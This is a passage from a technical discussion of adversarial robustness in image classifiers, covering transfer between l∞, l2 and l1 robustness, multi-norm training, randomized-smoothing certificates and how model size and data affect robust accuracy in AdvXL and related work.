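| XCiT-S, trained for l∞ | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 |
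| After one epoch for l2 | 71.5 | 35.9 | 51.4 | 9.5 |
| After one epoch for l1 | 65.8 | 25.2 | 47.1 | 33.9 |
| ResNet-50, trained for l∞ | 62.9 | 29.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| After one epoch for l2 | 62.9 | 25.5 | 41.5 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained for l2 | 58.7 | 25.0 | 40.5 | 14.0 |
| After one epoch for l∞ | 59.1 | 31.5 | 40.1 | 7.5 |

One epoch of l2 training raises both transformers' robust accuracy by about six points under l2 and lowers it by four to six points under l∞. The l∞-trained ResNet-50 loses a similar amount under l∞ but gains 23.8 points under l2, which brings its l2 robust accuracy level with that of the network trained for l2 from the start.

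In the last row, the ResNet-50 trained first for l2 and then for one epoch for l∞ scores 31.5% under l∞, slightly above the network trained only for l∞, and keeps almost all of its l2 accuracy. This level of l∞ robustness therefore doesn't require l2 accuracy as low as the 17.7% of the network trained only for l∞, although that network has 3.8 points more clean accuracy. One epoch may also be too short to erase the effect of the l2 training, and longer l∞ training might gradually lower the l2 score.

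The transformers' losses in l∞ robust accuracy are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning changes the norm and can also change the augmentation and other parts of the training recipe. A control that continued l∞ training for one epoch under the new recipe would help separate these effects, but Croce and Hein report none for these networks. Some of the loss may therefore be unrelated to the switch to l2.

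Even when training includes no l2 attacks, the training loss can affect how well a transformer's l∞ robustness transfers to l2. In the 2025 image-similarity tests by Croce and colleagues, one l∞-trained CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 13.2 points lower under an l2 budget of 3 than under an l∞ budget of 4/255. It was trained without labels to keep the features of a perturbed image close to those the original network gives the clean image. A version trained against the same l∞ budget with ImageNet labels scored only 2.8 points lower under l2, at 72.1% compared with 74.9% under l∞. These tests measured similarity judgments rather than ImageNet classification.

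### Resisting both budgets on the same image

An attacker in practice may choose whichever budget works. Robust accuracy against the union of the l∞ and l2 budgets is the share of images that a model labels correctly for every perturbation in either ball:

union accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over δ in B∞ ∪ B₂ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ],

where B∞ and B₂ are the two balls, restricted as usual to valid pixel values. In a test, an image counts only if both attacks fail on it. Five images are enough to show why this can be lower than either separate score:

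| Image | Clean | Under l∞ | Under l2 | Under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

If a model has clean accuracy c and robust accuracies a and b, its union accuracy lies between a + b − c and the smaller of a and b. The lower limit holds because any image that survives at least one attack must also be classified correctly without an attack. The 250-epoch ViT-B with a convolutional stem from Singh and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 76.3% and separate robust accuracies of 54.7% and 56.3%, so its union accuracy is between 34.7% and 54.7%.

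#### Training for three norms with two attacks

The most direct way to make a network robust to a union of norms is to run one attack per norm on every batch and train on the one with the highest loss. With three norms, this takes nearly three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein's E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training) runs only one attack per batch, in either l1 or l∞ and never in l2. It picks each norm with probability proportional to the network's running error rate under that norm. If those rates are 80% under l1 and 60% under l∞, the next batch uses l1 with probability 80/140, or 57%.

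The reason for leaving out l2 comes from linear classifiers. A linear classifier's score changes by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ, so a blend of two perturbations changes the score by the same blend of their effects. It can't do more harm than the worse of the two. A linear classifier that resists the l1 and l∞ balls therefore also resists every blend of their members, a set called the convex hull. The largest l2 ball inside this hull has a radius of about

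√(ε₁ · ε∞) = √(255 × 4/255) = 2,

which is the l2 budget in these tests. The blends matter a great deal here. On a 224 × 224 image, the largest l2 ball that fits inside the l1 and l∞ balls themselves, without blends, has a radius of only 0.66.

Neural networks aren't linear, so the argument is only a guide, but the results after one epoch support it. The last column counts images that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks in all three norms.

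| Starting network | Clean | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 | l1 255 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, l∞ (MadryLab) | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ResNet-50, l∞ (Bai) | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| DeiT-S, l∞ | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S, l∞ | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
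| ResNet-50, l2 (MadryLab) | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

XCiT-S reaches 51.3% robust accuracy under l2 without training on l2 attacks, compared with 51.4% after one epoch of l2 training. DeiT-S reaches 46.1% in both cases. Without l2 training, however, XCiT-S has 3.5 points lower clean accuracy than after l2 training alone. Training the l2-based ResNet-50 for three epochs instead of one improved every score by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

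The final column also narrows the range for the share of images that survive both the l∞ and l2 attacks. An image that survives all three attacks also survives these two, so the fine-tuned XCiT-S resists both l∞ 4/255 and l2 2 on between 26.7% and 36.4% of images. The true figure is probably near the top of that range. For every fine-tuned network in the table, the share that survives all three attacks is at most 2.3 points below the lowest single-attack score, so most images that a network misclassifies under one attack are also misclassified under the hardest attack.

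### Must robustness in one norm cost robustness in another?

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, in a simple statistical setting, there must be a trade-off between robustness to different types of perturbation. A toy problem with two images, built for the usual ImageNet budgets, shows how such a trade-off can arise.

Each image has 150,528 values. In the light image, one marker value is 1 and all the others are 0.5 + 2/255. In the dark image, the marker is 0 and the others are 0.5 − 2/255. If the attacker can only make l∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, a classifier that reads the marker is always correct, because the marker can change by at most 4/255. If the attacker can only make l2 perturbations of norm up to 2, a classifier that averages the other values is always correct, because moving that average to 0.5 takes an l2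 norm of 3.04.

Suppose a mixed image has the marker at 1 and the other values at 0.5 − 2/255. An l∞ attacker can reach it from the light image by lowering all the other values by 4/255. An l2 attacker can reach it from the dark image by changing only the marker, which uses half the budget. Whatever label a classifier gives the mixed image, one of the two attacks succeeds. Perfect robustness is therefore possible against each budget separately, but no classifier can have more than 50% accuracy against an attacker who may use either.

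The conflict arises when the data contain only two kinds of evidence, one that an l2 attacker can reverse and one that an l∞ attacker can reverse. Photographs also contain other kinds, such as a contrast of 0.3 between an object and its background over 10,000 values. Removing that contrast by changing only the object takes an l2 norm of 30, and a change of 4/255 per value barely reduces it. A classifier that relies on such evidence can resist both attacks. The proof therefore shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable for some data, but its size on ImageNet has to be measured by experiment.

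On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the trade-off between l∞ and l2 robustness is severe. Croce and Hein's network trained at an l∞ budget of 0.3 has 90.0% robust accuracy in that norm and 8.4% at an l2 budget of 2, while a network trained for l2 has 70.7% under l2 and 0% under l∞. Training with l1, l2 or l∞ chosen at random for each batch gives 62.0% under l∞ and 65.7% under l2. Tramèr and Boneh found that MNIST models trained against all three norms reached only 50% robust accuracy. They attribute this partly to gradient masking, so the shortfall reflects the difficulty of training as well as a conflict between the norms.

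On CIFAR-10, training against several norms can lower robust accuracy only slightly. A ResNet-18 trained on the worst of three attacks scores 45.7% under l∞ and 66.0% under l2, compared with 48.1% and 68.7% for networks trained in one norm. But the loss can also be large. Three epochs of E-AT lowered a much bigger network's l∞ accuracy by 11.3 points and raised its l2 accuracy by 11.3.

The ImageNet results suggest that training for all three norms involves a modest trade-off. The l∞-trained networks lose between 2.5 and 7.5 points under l∞ when fine-tuned this way, though the recipe change may account for part of the loss. The l2-trained ResNet-50 improves in every norm. The ViT-B with a convolutional stem from Singh and colleagues, trained only against l∞ attacks, scores higher under both l∞ and l2 than any of these fine-tuned networks. But it is also much larger and was trained for far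 longer, so the comparison doesn't show that l2 training wouldn't help it.

A model that resists both l∞ and l2 attacks isn't necessarily robust to an attacker who blends the norms, for example by using half of each budget at once. Blending gives no advantage against a linear classifier, but Tramèr and Boneh found that such attacks further lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

### Certified accuracy

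A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given radius changes the model's predicted label for an image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which this proof succeeds, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack is an upper bound, because an attack can miss a perturbation that changes the label.

The usual method for networks of ImageNet size is randomised smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It is the vote over noisy copies of an image that Shao and colleagues used to certify ViT-S. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and p the probability that the underlying network labels a noisy copy correctly. An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the centre of the noise by δ. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right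 angles to δ separates the noisy copies that the network gets right from those it gets wrong, and p then falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The correct label keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which gives the certified radius

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The proof treats the network as a black box, so it applies to transformers as well as small convolutional networks. The radius is in l2 because the overlap of two shifted Gaussians depends only on the Euclidean distance between their centres. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the method to other noise distributions, which give other guarantees.

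Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certifier estimates a lower limit from samples, which caps the radius. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies get the right label, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is only 99.93%, which gives r = 3.2σ.

| Noise σ | p needed for l2 0.5 | p needed for l2 2 | Largest radius from 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.7% | Out of reach | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 99.997%, out of reach | 1.6 |
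| 1.0 | 69.1% | 97.7% | 3.2 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. Even σ = 0.25 is 64/255 per value, which gives the noise an l2 norm of about 97 over the whole image. Most classifiers do poorly on images this noisy unless they have trained on them.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) deals with this by using a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step, to clean each noisy copy before a classifier labels it. For ImageNet, the paper combines a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter BEiT-large transformer, which is about the size of a ViT-L and has 88.6% clean accuracy on its own. Both networks come from previous work. Earlier denoised smoothing also used ready-made classifiers but had to train its own denoiser. The tests use the three noise levels in the table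 and 10,000 samples per image. The paper reports the best certified l2 robustness at the time on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The certificate applies only to the full system of added noise, denoiser, BEiT and vote, so BEiT alone has no guarantee. Certification is also slow, because each image requires running both large networks 10,000 times.

#### A certificate at l2 0.5 and an AutoAttack score at l2 2

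A smoothed system with 60% certified accuracy at l2 0.5 isn't necessarily more robust than an adversarially trained model with 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at l2 2. The certificate guarantees at least 60% at radius 0.5 but nothing at radius 2, where the smoothed system's true accuracy could be zero. The AutoAttack score means that the adversarially trained model's true accuracy is at most 50% at radius 2, but it could be well above 60% at radius 0.5. MadryLab's ResNet-50 gains 11 points when only the radius changes, from 2 to 0.5.

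If model A's certified accuracy at l2 2 is higher than model B's accuracy under attack at l2 2 on the same images, A is more robust at that radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error. If it is lower, the comparison doesn't show which model is more robust, because A may be more robust than its certificate proves and B less robust than its accuracy under attack suggests. For example, an early certified defence for ImageNet has a claimed certified accuracy of 12% at l2 3, while MadryLab's ResNet-50 scores 35.1% under PGD at that radius. The gap could come from the models, from a loose certificate or from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

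l2 certificates are of little use under l∞. A certified l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255. Guaranteeing an l∞ radius of 4/255 this way would require a certified l2 radius of 6.09. Certifying that radius with 10,000 samples takes noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.9, nearly twice the full range from black to white.

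## From ViT-B to ViT-L and larger models

RobustBench's ImageNet list has no ViT-L, and robust models from different groups differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of size. Wang and colleagues come closer to isolating it, because they trained ViT-B, ViT-L and larger transformers with a single method, AdvXL, using only l∞ attacks.

### Two-stage training

Adversarial training quickly becomes unaffordable as models grow. AdvXL saves computation by doing most of the training on small images. In the first stage, the model trains on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, with one attack step per batch. A ViT with 16-pixel patches then processes 49 tokens instead of 196, which cuts the computation to about a quarter. In the second stage, the model trains on 224-pixel images with three attack steps, but on far fewer of them. On ImageNet-1K, the first stage covers 256 million images,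 or 200 epochs, and the second covers 38.4 million, or 30 epochs. (Elsewhere the paper gives 20 epochs for the second stage.)

Wang and colleagues chose these settings by experimenting with ViT-B. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-20 at l∞ 4/255.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages at 224 pixels | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| First stage at 160 pixels | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| First stage at 112 pixels (the standard setting) | 73.0 | 52.5 |
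| First stage at 96 pixels | 70.0 | 49.9 |
| First stage with a random 75% of patches hidden | 67.3 | 46.5 |
| First stage at 112 pixels, no second stage | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| Standard setting, one attack step in the second stage | 75.0 | 50.6 |

Shrinking the images works much better than hiding patches, although both leave 49 tokens. The second stage adds 13.2 points of robust accuracy. Stronger attacks in the first stage make little difference, as two steps give 52.6% and three give 52.5%. However, the standard setting, which uses small images, is 2.0 points less robust than training at 224 pixels throughout.

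### The step from ViT-B to ViT-L

The table below shows how the results change with the model, the data and the number of images seen in the first stage. All models share a second stage of 38.4 million images at 224 pixels. A plus sign marks a dataset used in addition to ImageNet-1K, and compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

| Model | Data | First stage | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
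| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million at 112 pixels | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million at 112 pixels | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million at 112 pixels | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | + ImageNet-21K | 256 million at 112 pixels | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | + ImageNet-21K | 789 million at 112 pixels | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | + ImageNet-21K | 789 million at 84 pixels | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
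| ViT-L/16 | + LAION-400M | 2.56 billion at 112 pixels | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | + DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion at 84 pixels | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

In the matched comparison (the first two rows), ViT-L has 1.8 points higher clean accuracy and 2.2 points higher robust accuracy than ViT-B. The paper's text lists both gains as 1.8 points, but the robust accuracies it lists, 52.5% and 54.7%, are 2.2 points apart. It also lists ViT-L and ViT-H as having about two and four times as many parameters as ViT-B, which is too low, since the usual counts give 3.5 and 7.3 times.

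The 2.2-point gain would be just outside sampling error on 5,000 images even if the two models had been tested on separate samples. But each score comes from one training run, so the gain includes any chance difference between runs. Under PGD-20, ViT-L still correctly classifies 73.1% of the images it gets right without an attack, compared with 71.9% for ViT-B. Better clean accuracy could therefore explain most of ViT-L's gain in robust accuracy, but not all of it.

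ViT-L used 3.4 times as much computation as ViT-B, but extra computation can also go into training ViT-B on larger images. The ViT-B trained at 224 pixels throughout scores 54.5% under PGD-20 and 75.5% on clean images, matching ViT-L on robust accuracy and slightly beating it on clean accuracy. The compute figures in the table match a simple count of one forward pass per training image for each attack step, plus one for the update. By that count, the full-resolution ViT-B took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than the 1.7 × 10¹⁹ for ViT-L. At this compute budget, larger training images improved robustness as much as a larger model did. ViT-L would probably gain from full-resolution training as well, but Wang and colleagues don't report that run.

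They also don't report AutoAttack scores for either model. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy varies by more than two points from model to model, so ViT-L's lead could grow or disappear under AutoAttack.

### Are the larger models short of data?

On ImageNet-1K, ViT-H scores only 0.2 points higher than ViT-L under PGD-20, though it takes more than three times the computation. On ImageNet-21K, with about 13 million images, the gap is 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need a larger training set to reach their potential, much as large language models do.

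The clearest support comes from the two ViT-L runs that used the same model, schedule and compute, and trained on 256 million images each in the first stage, counting repeats. The run with ImageNet-1K alone used each image about 200 times. Adding ImageNet-21K reduced this to about 20 times and raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4 points.

The comparison between ViT-L and ViT-H is less controlled. ViT-H uses 14-pixel patches, which give more tokens for the same image, and it trains with two attack steps in the first stage instead of one. The extra step probably matters little, since it made almost no difference for ViT-B, but the number of tokens may matter more. On ImageNet-1K, ViT-H had 64 tokens per image in the first stage and ViT-L had 49, which should have favoured ViT-H. On ImageNet-21K, ViT-H trained on 84-pixel images and had only 36 tokens. The ViT-B trained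 at 96 pixels also had 36, and it lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy compared with the standard setting. If the number of tokens affects ViT-H in the same way, the gain from size is even smaller than 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K and larger than 2.2 on ImageNet-21K, which would strengthen the case that ViT-H was short of data.

Training length is harder to rule out because the ViT-H run with ImageNet-21K saw three times as many images in the first stage as the run without it. The larger model may have needed longer training rather than new images. A ViT-H trained on ImageNet-21K for 256 million images would separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues mention that longer training on ImageNet-1K brought diminishing gains for ViT-L in early experiments, but they give no figures and didn't repeat the test with ViT-H.

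Extra data seems to help most when it is part of adversarial training. Singh and colleagues found no additional benefit from starting with a network pre-trained on clean ImageNet-21K images instead of ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, Mo and colleagues found that clean pre-training on ImageNet-1K was very useful, but that using ImageNet-21K instead slightly lowered robust accuracy. AdvXL trains the model on attacked versions of the extra images, so the model can learn which of their features survive an attack.

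The table includes no ViT-B trained on the larger datasets, so the 2.2-point gain from ViT-B to ViT-L applies only to ImageNet-1K. If ViT-L was also short of data there, its lead over ViT-B would grow on ImageNet-21K or LAION-400M.

### What the 71.0% record combines

AdvXL's best-known result is a ViT-g/14, with about a billion parameters, that reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at l∞ 4/255. The previous best was 59.6%, from a Swin-L trained only on ImageNet-1K. The ViT-g has five times as many parameters as the Swin-L. It also trained on a dataset of about 1.3 billion images, saw more than 13 times as many images, took 12 times the computation and finished its training at 336 pixels instead of 224. (RobustBench's list doesn't include it.)

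The PGD-20 results give a rough idea of how much of such a gain comes from size. Between the ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K and the ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B, robust accuracy rises by 15.7 points. One route through the table divides the gain as follows:

| Change | Gain under PGD-20 |
|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L, on ImageNet-1K | 2.2 |
| Add ImageNet-21K, same number of images seen | 1.4 |
| See three times as many images | 2.2 |
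| ViT-L to ViT-H, with fewer tokens in the first stage | 2.2 |
| DataComp-1B, with 6.5 times as many images seen | 7.7 |

Size accounts for 4.4 of the 15.7 points on this route. If the model grows to ViT-H before the dataset changes, size accounts for only 2.4. Either way, most of the improvement comes with more data and longer training, and the last row doesn't show how much each contributes. A smaller model with more data can score higher with similar computation. The ViT-L trained with LAION-400M took 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations and scores 62.2%, while the ViT-H trained with ImageNet-21K took 8.1 × 10¹⁹ and scores 60.5%.

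#### Captions in place of labels

The two web datasets, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B, have captions but no class labels, so AdvXL trains the image model as CLIP does, by matching pictures with text. The image model turns each picture into a vector, and a pretrained text encoder, whose weights stay fixed, does the same for each caption. The loss is low when a picture's vector is closer to that of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. The attacker perturbs the picture to raise this loss, and the image model is trained to lower it.

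The size of the text encoder barely affects robust accuracy. The ViT-L trained on LAION-400M scores 62.2% under PGD-20 with a base or large text encoder and 62.3% with a huge one. The image-similarity tests by Croce and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the image model's size, because their large transformer was a CLIP model and their base-size one was a DINO model, which is trained without captions.

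#### The parameter count for ViT-H

The AdvXL comparison lists 304 million parameters for ViT-H, but its compute column suggests the usual 632 million. ViT-H and ViT-g trained on the same images at the same resolutions with the same number of attack steps, so their compute should be roughly proportional to their parameter counts. ViT-g used 1.6 times as much compute, which matches the ratio of its 1,013 million parameters to 632 million. If ViT-H had 304 million parameters, the ratio would be about 3.3.

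### Size and l2 accuracy

Wang and colleagues report l2 results for only two of their own models, both larger than ViT-L and both trained with DataComp-1B. These are AutoAttack scores at the usual radii:

| Model | Clean | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 | l1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The paper therefore doesn't show how the step from ViT-B to ViT-L affects l2 accuracy. It does compare ViT-H with the larger ViT-g, using the same data and schedule. ViT-g scores 1.2 points higher under l∞ and 0.6 points higher under l2. If the two scores are treated as coming from separate samples of 5,000 images, the margin of error on each difference is about ±1.8 points. The results are consistent with a small gain under both norms or no gain.

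#### A fixed l2 radius on larger images

The l2 scores of these two models are also hard to compare with those of models tested at 224 pixels. Both finished training on 336-pixel images, so Wang and colleagues presumably tested them at that size. An l2 budget of 2 spread evenly over a 336-pixel image changes each value by 0.9/255, compared with 1.3/255 at 224 pixels. By the √d rule, a budget of 2 at 336 pixels corresponds to a radius of 1.33 at 224 pixels.

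One network in the same comparison shows how much this can matter. It is a ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem from Singh and colleagues, trained at 224 pixels and tested at two sizes:

| Test size | Clean | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 | l1 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| 320 pixels | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |

Both rows use the same weights, but the l2 score rises by 9.2 points and the l∞ score by only 1.7. When Singh and colleagues enlarged the l2 radius in proportion to the image's side length, their models gained very little from higher resolution. Most of the 9.2-point gain therefore probably comes from the attack being weaker per pixel.

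AdvXL claims a gain of 14.2 points under l2, from this network's 56.2% at 320 pixels to the ViT-g's 70.4%. The two image sizes are close, so resolution should inflate that gain only slightly. It would have a larger effect on a comparison with the 250-epoch ViT-B from Singh and colleagues, which reached 56.3% under l2 at 224 pixels and isn't in the AdvXL table.

#### Smaller size steps tested in both norms

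Results for smaller models give some idea of what to expect from ViT-L. The models in each pair below come from the same group or model family and were trained against l∞ 4/255. All scores are from AutoAttack at 224 pixels. RobArch is a family of convolutional networks designed for adversarial training.

| Size step | Parameters (millions) | l∞ 4/255 | l2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S to ViT-B, EasyRobust | 22 → 87 | 39.2 → 43.0 | 32.2 → 47.3 |
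| ViT-M to ViT-B, patch stem | 39 → 87 | 47.2 → 50.0 | 49.0 → 52.1 |
| ViT-M to ViT-B, conv. stem | 40 → 87 | 48.8 → 52.6 | 50.6 → 54.4 |
| XCiT-S12 to XCiT-M12 | 26 → 46 | 41.8 → 45.2 | 46.2 → 48.2 |
| XCiT-M12 to XCiT-L12 | 46 → 104 | 45.2 → 47.6 | 48.2 → 49.4 |
| ResNet-50 to double width | 25 → 69 | 33.2 → 38.1 | 18.9 → 22.1 |
| RobArch-S to RobArch-L | 26 → 104 | 44.1 → 48.9 | 39.9 → 39.5 |
| ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B, patch stem | 50 → 89 | 52.3 → 54.3 | 43.8 → 48.5 |
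| ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B, conv. stem | 50 → 89 | 52.4 → 54.4 | 50.9 → 50.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L, conv. stem | 89 → 198 | 56.3 → 57.7 | 49.4 → 47.0 |

Each step up in model size raises the l∞ score by 1.4 to 4.9 points. The l2 score rises in all five transformer steps but falls in three of the five convolutional ones. RobArch-L has four times as many parameters as RobArch-S and scores 4.8 points higher under l∞ but no higher under l2.

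The largest drop is between ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L, where l2 accuracy falls by 2.4 points. Shorter training is unlikely to have caused it, although the large model trained for 100 epochs and the base model for 250. A ConvNeXt-B with the same stem scored 50.1% under l2 after 50 epochs, with one attack step fewer, and 49.1% after 250. A 100-epoch ConvNeXt-B would therefore probably score between 49% and 50%, still above the large model's 47.0%. Error in the attack's measurements is a more serious concern. Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of several networks from the same group by three to four points at l2 3. If the error at l2 2 differs between the base and large models, that difference could account for the whole gap.

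The gains from increasing transformer size suggest that a ViT-L would also beat a ViT-B under l2. These gains range from 1.2 to 3.8 points under l2, excluding the EasyRobust pair, whose small model did unusually badly in that norm. However, the largest of these transformers has 104 million parameters, a third as many as ViT-L. In the XCiT family, the second increase in size also improves robust accuracy less than the first under both norms, and ImageNet-1K may already have too little data for a ViT-L.

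A direct test would be to run AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 2 on the ViT-B and ViT-L that AdvXL trained on ImageNet-1K, both at 224 pixels and on the same 5,000 images. This would take little compute compared with training the models.

### ViT-B and ViT-L on CIFAR-10

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes a matched comparison of the two sizes under both norms, but on CIFAR-10. Its models split each 32 × 32 image into 2 × 2 pixel patches, which gives 256 tokens. The ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters and the ViT-L/2 has 302 million.

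They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss rewards correct labels on clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs for a clean image and its perturbed copy. Because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, they added 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. They trained separate networks for l∞ and l2 and used AutoAttack to test each one only in the norm it was trained on.

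| Training and test budget | Epochs | ViT-B/2 | ViT-L/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ 8/255 | 2,000 | 71.31 | 72.17 |
| l∞ 8/255 | 6,000 | 72.52 | Not reported |
| l∞ 8/255 | 10,000 | Not reported | 74.97 |
| l2 0.5 | 2,000 | 85.40 | 85.67 |
| l2 0.5 | 6,000 | 85.86 | 86.06 |

After equal training, ViT-L's robust accuracy is higher than ViT-B's by 0.86 points under l∞ and by 0.27 and 0.20 points under l2. The l2 gain is also smaller as a share of ViT-B's errors. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-L makes 3.0% fewer errors than ViT-B under l∞ and 1.8% fewer under l2. A lead of 0.27 points is 27 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which is too few to establish that size helps under l2.

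Longer training improves robust accuracy at least as much as a larger model does. Tripling the training of ViT-B to 6,000 epochs adds 1.21 points under l∞ and 0.46 under l2, which puts it slightly ahead of a ViT-L trained for 2,000 epochs in both norms. The two runs take about the same time, because ViT-L processes 3.18 batches per second and ViT-B processes 10.34. Training ViT-L for 10,000 epochs added another 2.8 points under l∞, but Wu and colleagues report no ViT-B trained for that long.

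Training data affects robust accuracy far more than model size does here. In a shorter series of runs, the ViT-B/2 scored 56.9% under 40-step PGD at l∞ 8/255 when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, and 73.8% when 90% of the training images were generated. Wu and colleagues describe transformers as needing a lot of data and being prone to overfitting, and Wang's group reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet.

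These results are weak evidence about transfer between norms on ImageNet. Each network was tested on the same type of attack it was trained on, while the ImageNet transformers were trained only on l∞ attacks and then tested on l2. The absolute scores also can't be compared with the ImageNet scores, because these tests used an l2 radius of 0.5 and much smaller images.

### How much the recipe changes a ViT-B

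On ImageNet, published ViT-Bs differ from one another far more than ViT-L differs from ViT-B in the matched comparison. All the models below were trained against l∞ attacks, and the last column gives their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at l∞ 4/255.

| ViT-B trained by | Epochs | Attack steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues, plain training | 10 | 5 | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| Mo and colleagues, modified training | 10 | 5 | 69.1 | 34.6 |
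| EasyRobust toolkit | 90 | 3 | 70.4 | 43.0 |
| Singh and colleagues | 50 | 2 | 73.3 | 50.0 |
| Singh and colleagues, conv. stem | 50 | 2 | 74.4 | 52.6 |
| *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* | 300 | 2 | 76.6 | 53.5 |
| Singh and colleagues, conv. stem | 250 | 2 | 76.3 | 54.7 |

The scores range from 28.8% to 54.7%, a spread of nearly 26 points and about twelve times the 2.2-point gain from ViT-B to ViT-L. Part of this spread comes from the two ten-epoch runs, which Mo and colleagues kept short to save time. Excluding those runs and results with the convolutional stem, the scores still range from 43.0% to 53.5%.

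Training length and the number of attack steps don't fully explain the order. The 50-epoch ViT-B with a patch stem scores 7.0 points higher than the EasyRobust model, which trained for 90 epochs with more attack steps. If each attack step and each update counts as one pass, the higher-scoring model needed less than half as many passes of adversarial training. However, it started from a network already trained to classify clean images, and the count excludes that training. The model from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* did well from random weights, but needed 300 epochs.

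The training recipe also matters when comparing a ViT-L from one group with a ViT-B from another. AdvXL's ViT-L, trained on ImageNet-1K, scores 54.7% under PGD-20. Other robust ImageNet models score about 1.6 to 4.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. If the same holds here, this ViT-L would score between 50% and 53% under AutoAttack, below the two best ViT-Bs in the table. Training the 300-epoch ViT-B took 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 1.7 × 10¹⁹ for the ViT-L, so the ViT-B's likely lead is not evidence against larger models trained equally thoroughly.

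On CIFAR-10, the differences between recipes are just as large. Mo and colleagues trained a ViT-B for 40 epochs on real images, starting from clean ImageNet-1K weights, and it reached 49.1% under AutoAttack at l∞ 8/255. Their ViT-S reached 46.4%, so size added 2.7 points. Wu and colleagues used smaller patches, generated images and much longer training, and their ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% at the same radius.

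Mo and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs did not help ViT-B and might reduce its robustness, while Wu and colleagues got better results by tripling it. The amount of data could explain this difference, because a network that sees the same 50,000 images repeatedly can overfit to them, whereas 50 million generated images provide far more variety.
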